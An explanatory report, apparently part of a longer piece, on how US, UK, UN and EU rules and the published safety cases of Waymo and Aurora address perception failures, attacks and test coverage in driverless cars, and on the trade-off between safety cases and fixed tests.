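In the United States, a company needs no federal approval to launch an automated car that meets existing vehicle standards. The government voted for the global regulation, so it is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of it, but it may decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance. Comments are open until July 2027. NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls after something goes wrong, as it did with Waymo.

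The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, much as the UN does. China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global regulation and adds provisions to it.

### What companies publish

Waymo and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, have published the structure of their safety cases. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) groups hazards into three layers, according to whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. A remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus would belong in the third. Waymo judges each new software release against a set of acceptance criteria.

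Aurora's 2021 framework starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. It splits this into five claims: that the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and trustworthy. Engineers then divide each claim until a test or document can support each part.

Aurora's structure shows clearly where an argument about unseen inputs or attacks belongs, while Waymo explains more about how it decides whether the evidence is good enough. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate for perception. Waymo publishes crash statistics for its fleet, and these are stronger evidence about the cars already on the road than any diagram of claims, but weaker evidence about the next software release. SMIRK's developers, who had no product to protect, published far more than either company.

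### Who must show what

No rule or standard described here requires a manufacturer to explain individual outputs of a perception network. The closest is SAE International's proposal for the UN guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. If the system were in a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and, if the system contributed, show the authority how it dealt with the causes before approval. The proposal includes no measure of how good the analysis must be. A manufacturer could give the cause as "the network missed the pedestrian" or "the training data contained too few people in dark coats", but only the second shows what engineers need to change. An authority could insist on the second kind of cause and ask for tests on altered images to support it.

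The main obligation concerning attacks comes from UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect it against them and test whether the protection works, and the approval authority checks that it has done so. The regulation sets no minimum accuracy under attack and no ε. It is also hard to apply to a sticker on a stop sign, because the attacker never touches the car's electronics. Pavlitska and colleagues showed that a threat analysis can include such stickers, but whether it does depends largely on the analyst thinking of them. The AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 calls for measures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to make a model err. For cars, this is one of the requirements the Commission has to take into account.

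Regulators ask for more on unseen inputs than on explainability or adversarial inputs, though they don't use the term. The manufacturer has to describe the ODD and show that its tests cover it. The European Commission proposed that authorities judge coverage by the operating environment, the car's skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together, because none of these is enough alone. The people in the tests should represent the broad range of road users likely to be in the ODD, which gives an assessor grounds to ask about wheelchair users. The authority may run its own confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A proposal from the United Kingdom adds that the car must be able to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and other road safety staff, with remote help if necessary.

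The rules leave the number of tests to the manufacturer. One Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to calculate how many participants they need and to state their assumptions. Another, on tests of how the system falls back to a safe state, removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. Manufacturers would only be asked to explain why they chose that number of scenarios. The taxi's engineers could cite the 3/p rule and test with 300 wheelchair users, while a competitor could test with 20 and give a different reason.

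In 2026, the group Sentient Futures asked for the regulation's definition of "other road user" to include animals. Experts noted that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some wondered whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the request further.

### Safety cases or fixed tests

OICA and CLEPA support the safety case because they believe it ensures a high level of safety and leaves room for innovation. Carmakers have an obvious interest in flexible rules, but there are also technical reasons to prefer them. A fixed limit on a perception network's errors may be too strict for one car and too lax for another, since a car that keeps stop signs in memory can tolerate far more misses than one that does not. Developers can also tune a car to a published test. A safety case that addressed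 conflicting rules might have revealed that Waymo's software gave the wrong priority to waiting for a school bus, which a fixed test of pedestrian detection could hardly have done.

Safety cases have a weakness because companies write them about their own products. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had not dealt with the hazard that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that anyone asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The authority therefore has to question the company's argument, and Sweden's remark suggests that authorities do not yet know how to do this for AI.

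Fixed tests require less trust. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking uses them, specifying speeds at which a car must stop without touching a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in the dark. Anyone with a track and a dummy can repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on how well the company argues. Euro NCAP's ratings work similarly. But a pass covers only the tested conditions, which are a very small part of what a driverless taxi encounters in a city.

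The two approaches are compatible, and the UN rules already partly combine them by letting authorities run tests to confirm claims in the safety case. An authority could go further and set a minimum for a few hazards that every city taxi faces. For example, it could require the taxi to brake in time in all of 300 test encounters with wheelchair users, which under the 3/p rule would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The company would still have to argue in its safety case that 1 per cent is low enough and that the test scenes resemble the streets where the taxi will drive.
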